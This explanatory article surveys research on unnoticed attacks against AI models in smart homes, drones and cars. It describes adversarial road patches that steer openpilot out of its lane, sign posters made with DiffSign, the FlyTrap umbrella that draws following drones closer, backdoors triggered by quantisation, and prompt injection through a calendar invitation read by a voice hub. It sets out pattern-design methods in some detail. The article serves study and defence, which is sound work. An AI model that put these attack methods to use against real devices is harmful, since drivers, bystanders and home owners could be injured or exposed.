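# Unnoticed attacks on AI in smart homes, drones and vehicles

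## How learned components work inside homes, drones and cars

Cameras, speakers, drones and cars increasingly contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from a trained model rather than hand-written rules. In a doorbell camera, the learned component distinguishes a visitor from a passing cat. In a car with driver assistance, it estimates where the lane runs and how far away the next vehicle is. Somebody who can make the component give a wrong answer can influence what the device does. Such an attack is unnoticed if the user gets no sign that they would recognise in time to act.

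Small built-in computers were being attacked long before homes had machine learning. *Introduction to IoT & Embedded Security*, a set of lecture slides by Long, describes the pay-television smart cards that hackers were breaking in the 1990s and the Mirai malware, which took over more than 600,000 cameras, printers, routers and similar devices and used them to flood other computers with traffic. In those cases the attacker broke into the device or its chip. If a device relies on a learned component, a printed pattern in front of its lens may also change what it does, even when the software is intact and the password is strong.

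### From sensor to motor

A sensor turns light, sound or movement into a voltage. Circuits amplify and filter the voltage, and a converter samples it and outputs a stream of numbers. Long's slides identify this stage as a point where false information can enter, since the rest of the device works only from these numbers. Sensor spoofing means sending a false physical signal that a sensor records as real. For example, laser light that a microphone registers as sound produces numbers much like those of real speech.

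*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI on phones, divides the software that runs it into layers that fit other devices well enough. Preprocessing puts the input into the format the model requires, for example by resizing an image or normalising its brightness values. The model file holds the trained weights, the structure of the network and extras such as the list of labels. A runtime, the program that executes the model, loads this file and sends each operation to the main processor, the graphics unit or a dedicated AI accelerator. On some devices, part of this happens inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor isolated from the rest of the software.

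On a phone, the chain usually ends with an answer on the screen, which a person can ignore if it looks odd. Homes, drones and cars have a further stage, in which decision logic, often a set of hand-written rules, turns the model's output into a command for a motor, a lock or a heater. In a drone, for example, nobody reviews the tracking model's output before it controls the propellers.

### A hub, a drone and a car

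When an owner asks a voice hub with a camera, such as Amazon's Echo Show, to turn up the heating, microphones record the sentence and a model on the hub detects the wake word, the name that activates the assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon announces four new Echo devices with custom silicon for Alexa* reports that Amazon's AZ3 chip filters background noise and improves wake-word detection by over 50% compared with earlier models, and that the AZ3 Pro in the Echo Show 8 and 11 also supports language and image models. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the newest Echo devices do speech, audio and visual processing on board, while Amazon's servers handle backend logic, store data and give access to large general-purpose models. The request for more heat therefore probably leaves the house as data and comes back as a command to the thermostat.

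Google's *Learn how Nest cameras detect sound and motion* states that the detection algorithms run on the home camera itself, which sends no data to the cloud unless the page specifically notes it. The system alerts the owner by phone when it detects something. If the model misses a person, the owner gets no alert, just as when nobody is there.

The drone is a consumer model that uses a camera to follow a person, typically from within 20 metres. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The drone first stores an image of the person as a template. A tracking model compares each new frame with the template and outputs candidate boxes, each with a centre, width, height and confidence score, and the software keeps the box with the highest score. Distance control then uses that box to steer the drone, which turns, tilts or climbs to keep the box centred and flies forwards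 or backwards to keep it the same size. A flight controller keeps the drone stable and carries out the commands, and no server is involved at any step.

The drone uses the size of the box around the person in place of a distance measurement. In a simple camera model, a person of height *H* at distance *d* appears *h = fH/d* pixels tall, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. A drone that starts at 10 metres and holds *h* constant will stay at 10 metres. If the vision model then starts drawing every box at half its proper height, a correctly working flight controller will move the drone forward until the person's image has doubled in height, which happens at 5 metres.

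The best-documented example in cars is openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma. It steers within the lane and follows the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises. It runs on a device that owners add to their existing cars, and the latest device uses a Snapdragon 845, a smartphone-class chip. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained openpilot's Cinque model for a simulated driving contest and describe its structure in *Lao Siji*. The input is eight pairs of camera frames, 0.2 seconds apart. A vision encoder with 352.9 million parameters (the individual weights) condenses each pair into 32 × 512 numbers. A network of 16.2 million parameters turns the sequence into a planned path, and output heads with another 12.5 million estimate, among other things, where the lead vehicle is. According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an unofficial set of notes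 on the code, the vision part runs at 20 frames a second, and the control code that turns the plan into steering and acceleration runs at 100 cycles a second.

Some of the speed control is still hand-written. Chill mode keeps a conventional rule for following the car ahead, according to comma's 2025 release notes, *openpilot 0.10*. Such rules can prevent many collisions. In simulation, the version that Gao and colleagues trained caused a front collision in about 15 of 433 scenes with a rule that caps speed according to the lead vehicle, and in 76 without it. But the rule takes the lead vehicle's position from the model, so it doesn't catch errors in that estimate.

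A separate microcontroller, the panda, sits between openpilot and the car's electronics. The principles in comma's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* require, among other things, that the driver can retake manual control immediately and that the car doesn't change its path too quickly for the driver to react. According to the company's *openpilot Documentation*, the code that enforces the safety model is on the panda, and comma's 2026 release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, describe the checks as threshold comparisons. This is a safety envelope, a set of limits that a simpler part enforces without relying on the learned component. It restricts how sharply the car can turn, but a slow drift towards the wrong lane could stay within every threshold, and the driver would then have to notice it.

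All the driving computation happens in the car. By default, the device uploads driving data, including road video, to comma's servers, and comma uses the data to train later models.

### Fitting a model onto a cheap chip

The parts of Cinque add up to 381.6 million parameters. At four bytes each they would fill about 1.5 gigabytes, and a doorbell has nothing like that to spare. Makers of small devices therefore use smaller models and often quantise them as well, which means storing the weights as small integers. The runtime gets an approximate weight *w* back from the stored integer *q* by the formula

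*w = s(q − z)*

Here the scale *s* is the size of one step, and the zero point *z* is the integer that represents a weight of zero. All weights in a group share the same *s* and *z*.

Let *s* be 0.01 and *z* be 128, with *q* running from 0 to 255. To store the weight 0.374, the conversion tool divides it by 0.01, rounds 37.4 to 37 and adds 128, which gives *q* = 165. On the device, the runtime computes 0.01 × (165 − 128) = 0.37, which differs from the original weight by 0.004. For any weight between −1.28 and 1.27, the difference is at most half a step, or 0.005. At one byte per weight, a model of Cinque's size would take about 382 megabytes.

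These errors are small, but they make the model on the device slightly different from the one its developers trained. Testing the original therefore does not fully cover the quantised copy, and Huang and colleagues describe an attack that uses this difference to avoid detection.

### Kinds of attack

An adversarial pattern is a picture or object designed to make an unaltered model give a wrong answer. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in the model itself that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be an object, a phrase, a state of the device or a hardware fault. Without the trigger, the device passes ordinary tests.

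Prompt injection is text, speech or an image that a language model treats as an instruction even though it did not come from the user. Language models are vulnerable to it because they receive their instructions and the material they work on in the same form. On a smart home hub, the injection could be a sentence in a calendar invitation that the owner only wanted read aloud.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended effect occurs. The rate means little without a definition of success. For example, making a tracking model draw a wrong box on recorded video does not show that the attack can change a drone's flight. Xie and colleagues point out that earlier work on tracking models ignored the control loop, in which each wrong output moves the drone and so changes the next image.

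How much the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's internals, such as its structure and weights, and can calculate which change to the input will alter the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only supply inputs and observe the outputs, or prepare the attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robots and vehicles, adds a grey-box case for partial access, for example through a programming interface. An attacker could plausibly gain white-box knowledge. Xie and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who buys the same model of drone and reverse-engineers it.

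### Who attacks, and at which point

Huang and colleagues sort attackers by what they control. An input-level attacker supplies data at the moment of use without touching the model or the device. A model-level attacker accesses the model file to copy it or change its weights. An execution-level attacker observes or disturbs the running computation, for instance by reading a decrypted model out of memory. Fault injection, which disturbs a chip physically or through its memory so that it computes a wrong value, is also an execution-level attack, although most of the survey's examples are model thefts.

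On a doorbell, a drone or a car, the input is probably the easiest thing for an attacker to reach. Anyone on the pavement can stand in front of the doorbell, the drone is designed to keep the person it follows in the middle of its picture, and the car films whatever other people have put up beside the road. On phones, by contrast, the survey regards control of the input as a strong and less practical assumption, because owners normally choose what they photograph or say. An attacker can extract the model file from a device they have bought, which helps them to design an attack, but to alter somebody else's car they must get a changed file into that car.

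Research on defending on-device models has done more to keep the models secret for their makers than to ensure correct results for their owners. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defences protected the maker's intellectual property. The count somewhat exaggerates the gap because it covers only work on models that run on the device. Xing and colleagues list adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately misleading examples, as a promising defence that does not fully solve the problem.

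The phone-centred scheme leaves out attacks made before the model is installed and attacks purely on the cloud side.

One way to attack these components is through the supply chain, which includes the training data, the ready-made models that developers download and adapt, and the tools that convert them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues mention numerous public repositories of such models. Reuse is common enough that one team exploited it to attack 38 of 53 Android apps, Huang and colleagues report. Training data can also come from customers. For openpilot 0.11, the company comma trained a simulator on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, then trained the driving model inside it. It is an open question whether a few tampered recordings could matter among so many. An attacker who tampers with the supply chain needs no access to a finished device, and a signature check will not catch the tampering,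 because a valid signature only confirms who issued the file.

The other route is through the manufacturer's servers, which distribute updates, hold accounts and, for the hub, run part of the assistant. Someone who controlled such a server could change the software on many devices without physical access to them. When comma created a separate software branch for one of its older devices, for example, the updater switched owners' devices to it automatically.

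### Differences from a web service

A company that runs a model only on its own servers keeps the model file private, and can log every query and replace the model quickly. It loses much of this control when the model ships inside a product. An attacker can buy the product, open it and test inputs for as long as they like, with no one monitoring the queries.

Long's slides also list scarce resources and limited user interaction as features of embedded devices. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey by Huckelberry and colleagues, which found that several strong protections were too demanding for microcontrollers, including TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. Lighter measures were still feasible, such as secure boot, which checks at start-up that the software is genuine. Phones and cars have more resources. A wall-mounted camera may have only one status light, and a drone often has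 no screen to show the user that its tracking has gone wrong.

People also keep locks, thermostats and cars for many years, longer than most AI models stay current, so old models can stay in use long after researchers have published attacks on them. For example, comma moved its comma three device to a separate branch. The device still receives bug fixes, but development effort has gone to its successor.

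AWS counts more than 600 million Alexa devices. They do not all run the same model, but units of the same product on the same software version generally load the same model file, so a weakness found in one purchased unit is likely to exist in the others. Whether an attack works on them still depends on the light, the distance and the camera angle.

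## What owners and investigators can notice

Owners cannot inspect the AI model in a camera or a car, so they can notice only what the device does, what it displays and what is in front of its sensors. Published attacks go unnoticed for five reasons, and a measure that helps with one often does not help with the others.

### Five reasons why attacks go unnoticed

People can't sense some of the signals used in attacks. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes how a radio signal from half a mile away made the GPS receiver of a University of Texas drone calculate that it was rising straight up, so the drone descended. The attack deceived a sensor and not a learned component, but in either case a bystander can see the drone descend without being able to tell that a signal caused it. An operator watching the drone's camera picture might notice that the landscape doesn't match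 the position on the map, but an owner whose drone is flying itself has little reason to check.

A backdoored model misbehaves only when triggered. A doorbell camera, for example, might report every visitor except people wearing a particular badge. It could work correctly for years, and the owner would discover the fault only by wearing the badge. The trigger can also be a production step, such as quantisation in the attack Huang and colleagues describe.

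Other attacks produce results that look like ordinary mistakes. Driver-assistance systems already brake for obstacles that aren't there, and *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) mentions serious rear-end collisions that followed. If an attacker's pattern made a car brake the same way, the driver would probably blame the car.

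A device can also leak data while behaving normally. According to Popular Science, a flaw in the manufacturer DJI's servers gave one customer access to the live cameras and microphones of nearly 7,000 robot vacuums. Such access doesn't necessarily change how a vacuum cleans.

An attack may cause harm faster than a person can react. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed road patches that took a car running openpilot out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds on average. They put a driver's average reaction time to a road hazard at 2.5 seconds.

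### Attacks in plain view

Many of these attacks are visible. If a car misreads an altered sign and shows a limit of 80 on the dashboard in a 50 zone, the driver can see the wrong number. The umbrella that Xie and colleagues used against person-following drones is also in plain view. Such attacks go unnoticed only if the people who see them don't recognise them as attacks, and studies of whether people do have produced very different results.

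In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean and altered pictures side by side. They picked out the altered picture in 94.5% of cases when it contained an older type of adversarial pattern, and in 4.2% when it contained the study's own, much fainter type. These people knew what they were looking for, so a passer-by is unlikely to do better. But the pictures were digital files, and a pattern that faint might not work once it is printed and viewed from a different angle.

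Patterns on the road can be much more obvious. In a user study for *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), participants saw a picture of a physical patch from earlier work, and 80% said they would take over the car. But when Sato and colleagues tested patches that imitate dirt on repaired asphalt, fewer than 25% of their 100 participants would have taken over before the most visible version began to work. For the two fainter versions, the share was below 15% at 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about the same as for a clean repair patch.

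An altered sign must also mean something different to the car than it does to people. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) asked 121 people what various signs showed and whether such signs were likely to appear in daily life. For one older attack with the word STOP in the image, 68% saw a stop sign. A car that stops there has read the sign much as most people would, so the researchers did not count such images as proper attacks.

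*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack that needs no printed pattern. Sunlight falls through slots in an opaque panel and forms strips that resemble lane markings. On a clear day, people watching simulated driving videos raised an alarm in 20% of trials with the strips, compared with 14% of trials without any attack. On a wet road, they missed the strips in 85% of trials. The simulated car moved at about 10 km/h or less, so viewers had far longer to look than a driver at normal speed, though they also had less reason to care because they were only watching a video.

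For a test with a real car, the researchers hung a 12.5-metre-long canopy above the road. They claim stealth only for the light pattern, not for the set-up. A driver may well take the strips of light for ordinary sunlight, but someone on the pavement could see the canopy and wonder what it was for.

### Drivers against a misled lane-keeping system

The 0.9-second figure comes from 80 scenarios that Sato and colleagues built from recorded drives, using a 2019 version of openpilot. They inserted each patch into the video digitally and calculated how the car would move. An attack succeeded if, within 2.5 seconds, the car shifted sideways far enough to cross the lane line, which was 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. Between 97.5% and 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the patch was.

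The limit of 2.5 seconds favours the attacker. Paula and colleagues say that drivers already steering by hand usually take 0.6 to 1.2 seconds to steer away from a sudden danger. In their own simulator study, drivers using partial automation needed 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel. Even the lower figure exceeds 0.9 seconds. The study measured these times from when the car began to cross the centre line, so a driver who notices nothing before then also loses the time the car spent drifting towards it.

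In their study, which involved no attack, 32 people drove a simulator with automated steering into a bend that was too tight for the system at that speed, because regulation limits how much sideways acceleration it may apply. The system was active for 31 of them, and none of those 31 kept the car out of the oncoming lane. Conditions were favourable, since participants were 24 to 46 years old and had no distracting task.

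A driver who reacts quickly can prevent a crash even after an attack has steered the car out of its lane. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), a simulated driver who reacted after 1.0 second prevented 77.5% of the accidents that steering attacks would have caused. The share fell to 48% with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and to 40% with 3.5 seconds.

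The car's warnings give the driver little extra time. Sato and colleagues fed the misleading lane positions from a simulated attack into openpilot on a Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs. The lane-departure warning stayed silent because it used the same lane detection that the attack had corrupted. The forward-collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never engaged. This test bypassed the camera, which the researchers checked separately with a printed miniature road, and they did not drive a real car over an attack patch on the road.

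Late warnings are also common without an attacker. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles that issued takeover requests 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane, while the average reaction time is about 2.7 seconds. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* uses the term silent failure for cases in which the automation fails without an explicit alert, for example because it has misclassified an object. Most attacks on a car's perception would probably cause silent failures, since nothing triggers a warning when the model detects a false lane line with high confidence.

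A driver who does notice may still do the wrong thing. In a second scenario, Paula and colleagues made the car brake for no reason with a truck behind it. Drivers could override the brake only by pressing the accelerator, and 25 of the 32 did not press it. Half of the group had received a written description of the system beforehand.

### Recording lights, covers and mute switches

A recording light helps against hidden recording by showing people that a sensor is on. It is most reliable when wired to the sensor's power supply, so that the same current runs both and software cannot turn on the sensor alone. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) note in *Somebody's Watching Me* that most webcam lights are wired to turn on with the camera, while software controls the others. They also cite an attack that bypassed a wired light. Brocker and Checkoway changed the firmware (the software inside the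 camera) of webcams in older Mac laptops and recorded video with the light off.

Many people miss the light even when it comes on. Portnoff and colleagues gave 98 people tasks on a laptop and had its webcam record for ten seconds without warning, with a blue light on next to the lens. When asked afterwards whether anything unexpected had happened during the screen task, 27.6% mentioned the light or the camera. The share rose to 45% when they could choose the light from a list of possible events. The webcam also recorded while the same people worked on a paper test in front of the laptop. Nobody mentioned the light from that test unprompted, and 5% chose it from the list. The paper test is more like living with a camera on a shelf, although an intruder who records for longer than ten seconds also gives people more chances to notice the light.

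In a second experiment with 81 people, some also had a large red camera symbol blinking on the screen. Of these, 93% noticed it during the screen task and 59% during the paper test. The symbol didn't improve understanding, and 25% of those who had it reported that the webcam had been recording, compared with 38% of those who had only the light. That difference could be due to chance. Because software drew the symbol, an attacker with full control of the laptop could remove it.

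An owner can learn little from the light on a device that is supposed to record all day. A security camera's light will be on whether the owner alone is watching or an intruder is watching too.

Microphones are harder to check than cameras because they have no lens to cover. Portnoff and colleagues pointed out that laptop microphones had no indicator at all. A physical mute switch can break the electrical connection to the microphone, which malware cannot restore. A button that only signals the software to stop listening doesn't provide this protection, but can look identical from outside. A mute switch also stops the voice assistant from working, which gives owners a reason not to use it, and it doesn't disable a camera in the same device.

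People also have to remember to use such protection. *Smart Webcam Cover* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes a film that automatically covers a laptop camera whenever it is not in use, developed partly because people forget manual covers. In the paper's survey of 200 users, 61.5% sometimes forgot to put a manual cover back after using the camera.

None of this protects against wrong decisions by a camera or microphone that is supposed to be on. If a camera mistakes a burglar for a shadow, it still records normally and its light stays on.

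### Notices and activity logs

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) measured what happens when someone tells owners that a device is infected with the Mirai malware. For the study, a European internet provider treated 220 infected customers in different ways. It quarantined some, blocking nearly all websites and showing a page about the infection in their browser. Within 14 days, 92% of these infections were gone. Customers who received only an email did no better than a control group that received nothing.

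Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared in the groups of customers that the provider had not notified, probably because Mirai usually doesn't survive a restart. But in the laboratory, most restarted devices were reinfected within an hour, and the researchers could not explain why so few customers' devices were.

The notices could not identify which device was infected. About a third of the quarantined customers ran a virus scanner on their computer, which cannot clean an infected camera. Others still found an effective remedy, and around 40% disconnected a device. Only half of the 16 email recipients interviewed remembered getting the message, and some customers suspected fraud. Quarantine is much harder to ignore, but it also cut off people who worked from home.

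Even a dramatic warning may not make drivers much more likely to take control. In *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023), 37 people worked on a word puzzle in a simulated self-driving car. When the turn signals failed to appear on the displays, 6 of 32 drivers took control. When a ransom demand with their own name filled the car's screen, 9 of 33 did, and the difference was not statistically significant. The ransomware didn't affect the driving, so leaving the automation on was not necessarily a mistake. One driver who took over crashed about four seconds after the demand appeared.

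A notice also depends on someone detecting the problem first. The provider learned of the Mirai infections because infected devices scan the internet for more devices to infect, and outsiders can record this traffic. A camera deceived by an adversarial pattern sends no unusual traffic, so outsiders can't detect the attack this way.

Activity logs, which list what a device has detected or done, could fill part of this gap if the owner reads them, but an attacker who controls the device may be able to edit them. Logs of a learned component usually record the model's conclusions, so they repeat its mistakes. For example, a log will have no entry for a person the camera failed to recognise, and it will list a lane marking where the car mistook a strip of sunlight for one.

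### What incident records can tell

The attacks on learned components described above were all experiments by researchers. Criminals have attacked connected devices on a large scale, but in the best-known cases they did not need to deceive a model. Mirai spread through default passwords, and the webcam extortionists whom Portnoff and colleagues mention used remote-control software.

A database of confirmed attacks can contain only cases that somebody recognised, investigated and reported. Crash investigations are likely to miss many attacks. According to Paula and colleagues, experts who reconstruct accidents do not currently consider how the driver and the driver assistance system affected each other, and they apply standard reaction times measured in manual driving. They could therefore attribute a crash to a driver's late reaction when it began with an attack that made the car's lane model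 detect the lane incorrectly.

Mirai infections were much easier to count than attacks that use a patch on the road. Çetin and colleagues monitored about 300,000 unused internet addresses, where no legitimate traffic should arrive, and recorded scans from more than 96 million infected addresses between January 2016 and April 2018. A patch produces no such traffic, and the attacker can remove it afterwards.

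A small calculation shows how little an empty record proves. If *N* attacks take place and each has a chance *r* of ending up as a confirmed report, independently of the others, the probability of no reports at all is

*(1 − r)ᴺ*

Nobody knows *r*. If it is 1%, fifty attacks would leave the record empty with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With no attacks, and ignoring false reports, the record is certain to be empty. An empty record is therefore more likely with no attacks than with fifty, but only by a factor of about 1.6. It can never be evidence for fifty attacks over none, because its probability cannot exceed 100%. Anyone who claims that hidden attacks are common needs other evidence, such as patches recovered from roads or altered model files found in customers' devices.

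### Logs for an investigator

Investigators of car crashes have had somewhat better data since October 2022, when a revision of UN Regulation No. 160 came into force. Newly produced vehicles are to store what their assistance systems did in the last five seconds before a collision, Paula and colleagues report. This can establish whether the car was steering itself. To find out why it steered the wrong way, an investigator would need more:

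- the raw camera frames, audio or satellite signals from before the event, since the attacker's pattern or false signal would be in these
- the model's outputs for the same moments, such as lane lines, boxes and confidence scores
- the commands to the motors and the actions of the driver or owner, all on one clock
- readings from independent sensors, which could contradict a false position or distance
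- the software version, the update history and a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, which changes if anybody alters the file
- a record of who connected to the device or its account, stored where an intruder on the device cannot edit it.

An investigator can run the recorded input through a clean copy of the same model. If the copy makes the same mistake, the cause is probably the input or a weakness the model has always had. If it doesn't, the installed file or the chip needs a closer look. A backdoor added before the manufacturer released the model would also be in the clean copy, so it is useful to test an independently trained model too.

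A replay still can't establish intent. It might show that a dark patch on the asphalt distorted the detected lane, but roads have accidental stains. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to find the patch or the person who laid it. The recordings needed for a replay are also intrusive. The road video that openpilot devices upload could preserve the decisive frames after a crash. A home camera or vacuum that kept raw footage for the same purpose would record the inside of people's homes, and an intruder could steal that footage.

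## Visual patterns that mislead cameras

An adversarial pattern can mislead a camera whose software is intact, because it exploits what the model learned in training. Such patterns are fairly easy to make for a picture on a screen. Outdoors, the distance, angle and light keep changing, and a pattern made for one exact view usually doesn't work from others. Attackers can also disturb a camera with laser or infrared light, or put words on a sign that a language model may obey. A printed pattern doesn't require a laser or infrared source, or a model that can read.

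### Designing a pattern for many views

Attackers deal with changing views by simulating them while they design the pattern. A program pastes the current version into photographs, each time with a random change of size, angle or brightness, and runs the vision model on the results. It measures how far the model's outputs are from the output the attacker wants, then changes the pattern slightly to reduce the average gap. After many rounds, the pattern works in most of the simulated views. In symbols, the attacker looks for the pattern *A* that makes

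*J(A) = E[ L( F( x ⊕ t(A) ), y ) ]*

as small as possible. Here *t* is a random change of view, *x* is a background photograph, and ⊕ stands for pasting the changed pattern into it. *F* is the vision model, *y* is the output the attacker wants, and *L* is the gap between the model's output and *y*. *E* means the average over all photographs and changes. Researchers call the method expectation over transformation.

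The program normally needs the model's weights to calculate how each pixel should change. An attacker without the weights can design the pattern on a similar public model, known as a surrogate.

For the umbrella that misleads person-following drones, Xie and colleagues tilted the simulated view by up to 5° in each direction, rotated the umbrella by up to 20° and varied the noise, brightness, contrast and colour. Their *L* was a weighted sum whose main part compared the tracking model's box with the smaller box they wanted. They added a term that rewarded high confidence, since a drone ignores low-confidence boxes, and a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so that the pattern would survive printing.

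*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* describes DiffSign, a method that adjusts the input of an image generator rather than the pixels directly. It produces a poster that a vision model recognises as a traffic sign but most people don't. Making one took 27 minutes on a single data-centre GPU, compared with 47 and 63 minutes for two older pixel-based methods.

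DiffSign exploits a difference between how people and models recognise signs. When the researchers removed the word "stop" from their description of a stop sign, people recognised a stop sign in 19% of the generated images, while the model recognised one in 82%. Removing the usual shape affected the model more, lowering its rate to 62%.

Lighting still affects the attack despite this preparation. The researchers filmed a 60-centimetre DiffSign poster from up to 30 metres away and ran a detection model on the video. The model detected a stop sign in 85.4% of the frames on a sunny day and in 47.8% at night. A poster that imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign worked in 96.6% of frames even at night.

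### Hidden signs in front of production cars

Most published success rates for such attacks come from public research models, and carmakers don't publish their own models. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) therefore drove four production cars past altered signs. They rebuilt three older attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to make a genuine sign undetectable, and prepared each with two surrogate models. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three a 25 mph limit, which made 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern.

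The team tested each combination three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in sunshine. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would have needed it.

Two of the 30 combinations worked, each in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The other 28 failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between research models.

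The patterns' earlier results did not reliably predict these. FTE had reached 89.8% in its original paper and had fooled an unnamed production car, but it fooled none of these four. RP2 had reached only 18.9%, yet one of its two versions hid the stop sign in every run.

Three successful runs are too few to show that a pattern always works. A pattern that works only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three runs about 5% of the time, if the runs were independent. Likewise, a pattern that failed three times might sometimes work.

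Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars did better than research models partly because they store the signs they detect. To test this, they showed each car a genuine sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. In three of the four cars, the display still behaved as if the sign were there. An attacker must keep a sign hidden from such a car during the whole approach, because after a single clear detection the car stores the sign until it has passed it.

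Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted all six patterns, and the car that missed the stop sign has memory.

The low speed probably also helped the cars detect the sign. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so a car at normal speed has far fewer chances to detect it. Hiding attacks might therefore work more often on a real road than they did on the roof.

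### Hiding a sign and inventing one

Suppose an attack succeeds in each frame with a probability of 0.9, independently of the other frames, and the camera takes 20 frames as the car approaches. The probability of hiding a sign in all 20 is

*0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12*

or about 12%. A false sign has to appear only once. It fails only if the attack fails in all 20 frames, so it succeeds with probability

*1 − 0.1²⁰*

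which is almost exactly 1. Even a weak pattern that works in 10% of frames would produce a false sign at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

Real frames are not independent, because two pictures taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical. A pattern that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next, so hiding a sign is easier than expected from the 12%, and making the model see a sign that isn't there is somewhat harder. A car may also wait for several matching frames before it accepts a sign.

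Wang and colleagues count chances by time instead of by frame. Let *d* be the distance over which the model normally detects the sign, *v* the car's speed and *τ* the time the car needs to memorise a sign. The approach then contains *m = d/(vτ)* chances. They divide the distance into *n* equal segments and measure *pᵢ*, the share of frames in segment *i* in which the attack works. The estimated success rates for a hiding attack and an appearing attack (a false sign) are

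*SysHA = ∏ pᵢ^(m/n)*

*SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢ)^(m/n)*

where ∏ multiplies the terms for all *n* segments. With *p* = 0.9 everywhere and *m* = 20, the formulas give the same results as the frame example. With *p* = 0.5 and only five chances, hiding succeeds in 3% of approaches and a false sign in 97%.

The estimate for hiding depends heavily on *τ*, which the experiments showed only to be one second or less. For a sign visible from 30 metres, a speed of 30 mph and *p* = 0.9, a *τ* of one second gives a success rate of 79%. A *τ* of 0.05 seconds, or one frame at 20 frames a second, gives about 1%. Wang and colleagues averaged over this whole range and over three speeds. Their results for hiding a stop sign from a model whose internals the attacker knows were:

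| Attack | Frames in which the sign was hidden | Weakest 5-metre stretch | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

FTE hid the sign in almost half of all frames, but it hardly worked between 15 and 20 metres, and a car that remembers signs would probably have stored it at that distance. On models the attacker didn't know, the three attacks hid the sign in 39.1% of frames on average, but their estimated success rate was 12.6%, which is much closer to the 6.67% measured in the cars. A version of SIB that makes models detect a stop sign that isn't there had an estimated success rate of 64.2% on unknown models, compared with 12.4% for the version that hides the sign.

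The outcome is harder to predict when an attack makes a car mistake one sign for another. It depends on whether the car keeps its first reading, made from far away, or replaces it with later ones, so that the reading made from the closest point counts.

The same reasoning should apply to a doorbell camera that alerts its owner after a single detection. A poster would cause a false alarm if the model mistook it for a person in just one frame, while a burglar's patterned jacket would have to prevent detection in every frame.

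### False signs on two production cars

The DiffSign road tests fit this prediction. DiffSign tested two production cars from leading brands, driving them past its posters ten times per scenario and clearing the car's memory between runs. The poster was either straight ahead or off to the side. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing.

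The comparison with the 6.67% for hiding attacks is not fair, because the cars, patterns and goals were all different. The tests also covered only two cars and two types of sign, on a sunny afternoon.

An experimenter in the back seat judged success by watching the displays, so the tests show what the cars recognised, not whether they would have braked. The researchers examined braking in a simulator, where a car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs but never for three older patterns. The model recognised at least one of those, SIB, only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision.

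The posters don't blend in especially well. In the researchers' survey of 121 people, only 41% thought an image like DiffSign's was likely to appear in daily life, though just 21% mistook the images for real signs. A driver might well notice the poster and still not connect it with the number on the dashboard.

### The umbrella and the following drone

A following drone that starts at a distance *d₀* from a person of height *H* keeps the person's apparent height at *fH/d₀* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. If an attack makes the model report only a share *r* of the true height, the drone keeps moving until

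*r · fH/d = fH/d₀*

which gives *d = r · d₀*. A drone that starts at 10 metres therefore settles at 3 metres if the reported height falls to 30% of the true one.

In FlyTrap, the attack by Xie and colleagues, the person hides behind an umbrella with an adversarial pattern, and the model draws its box around part of the umbrella. If the person is 1.7 metres tall and the box covers half the width of a one-metre umbrella, *r* is 0.5/1.7, or about 0.29.

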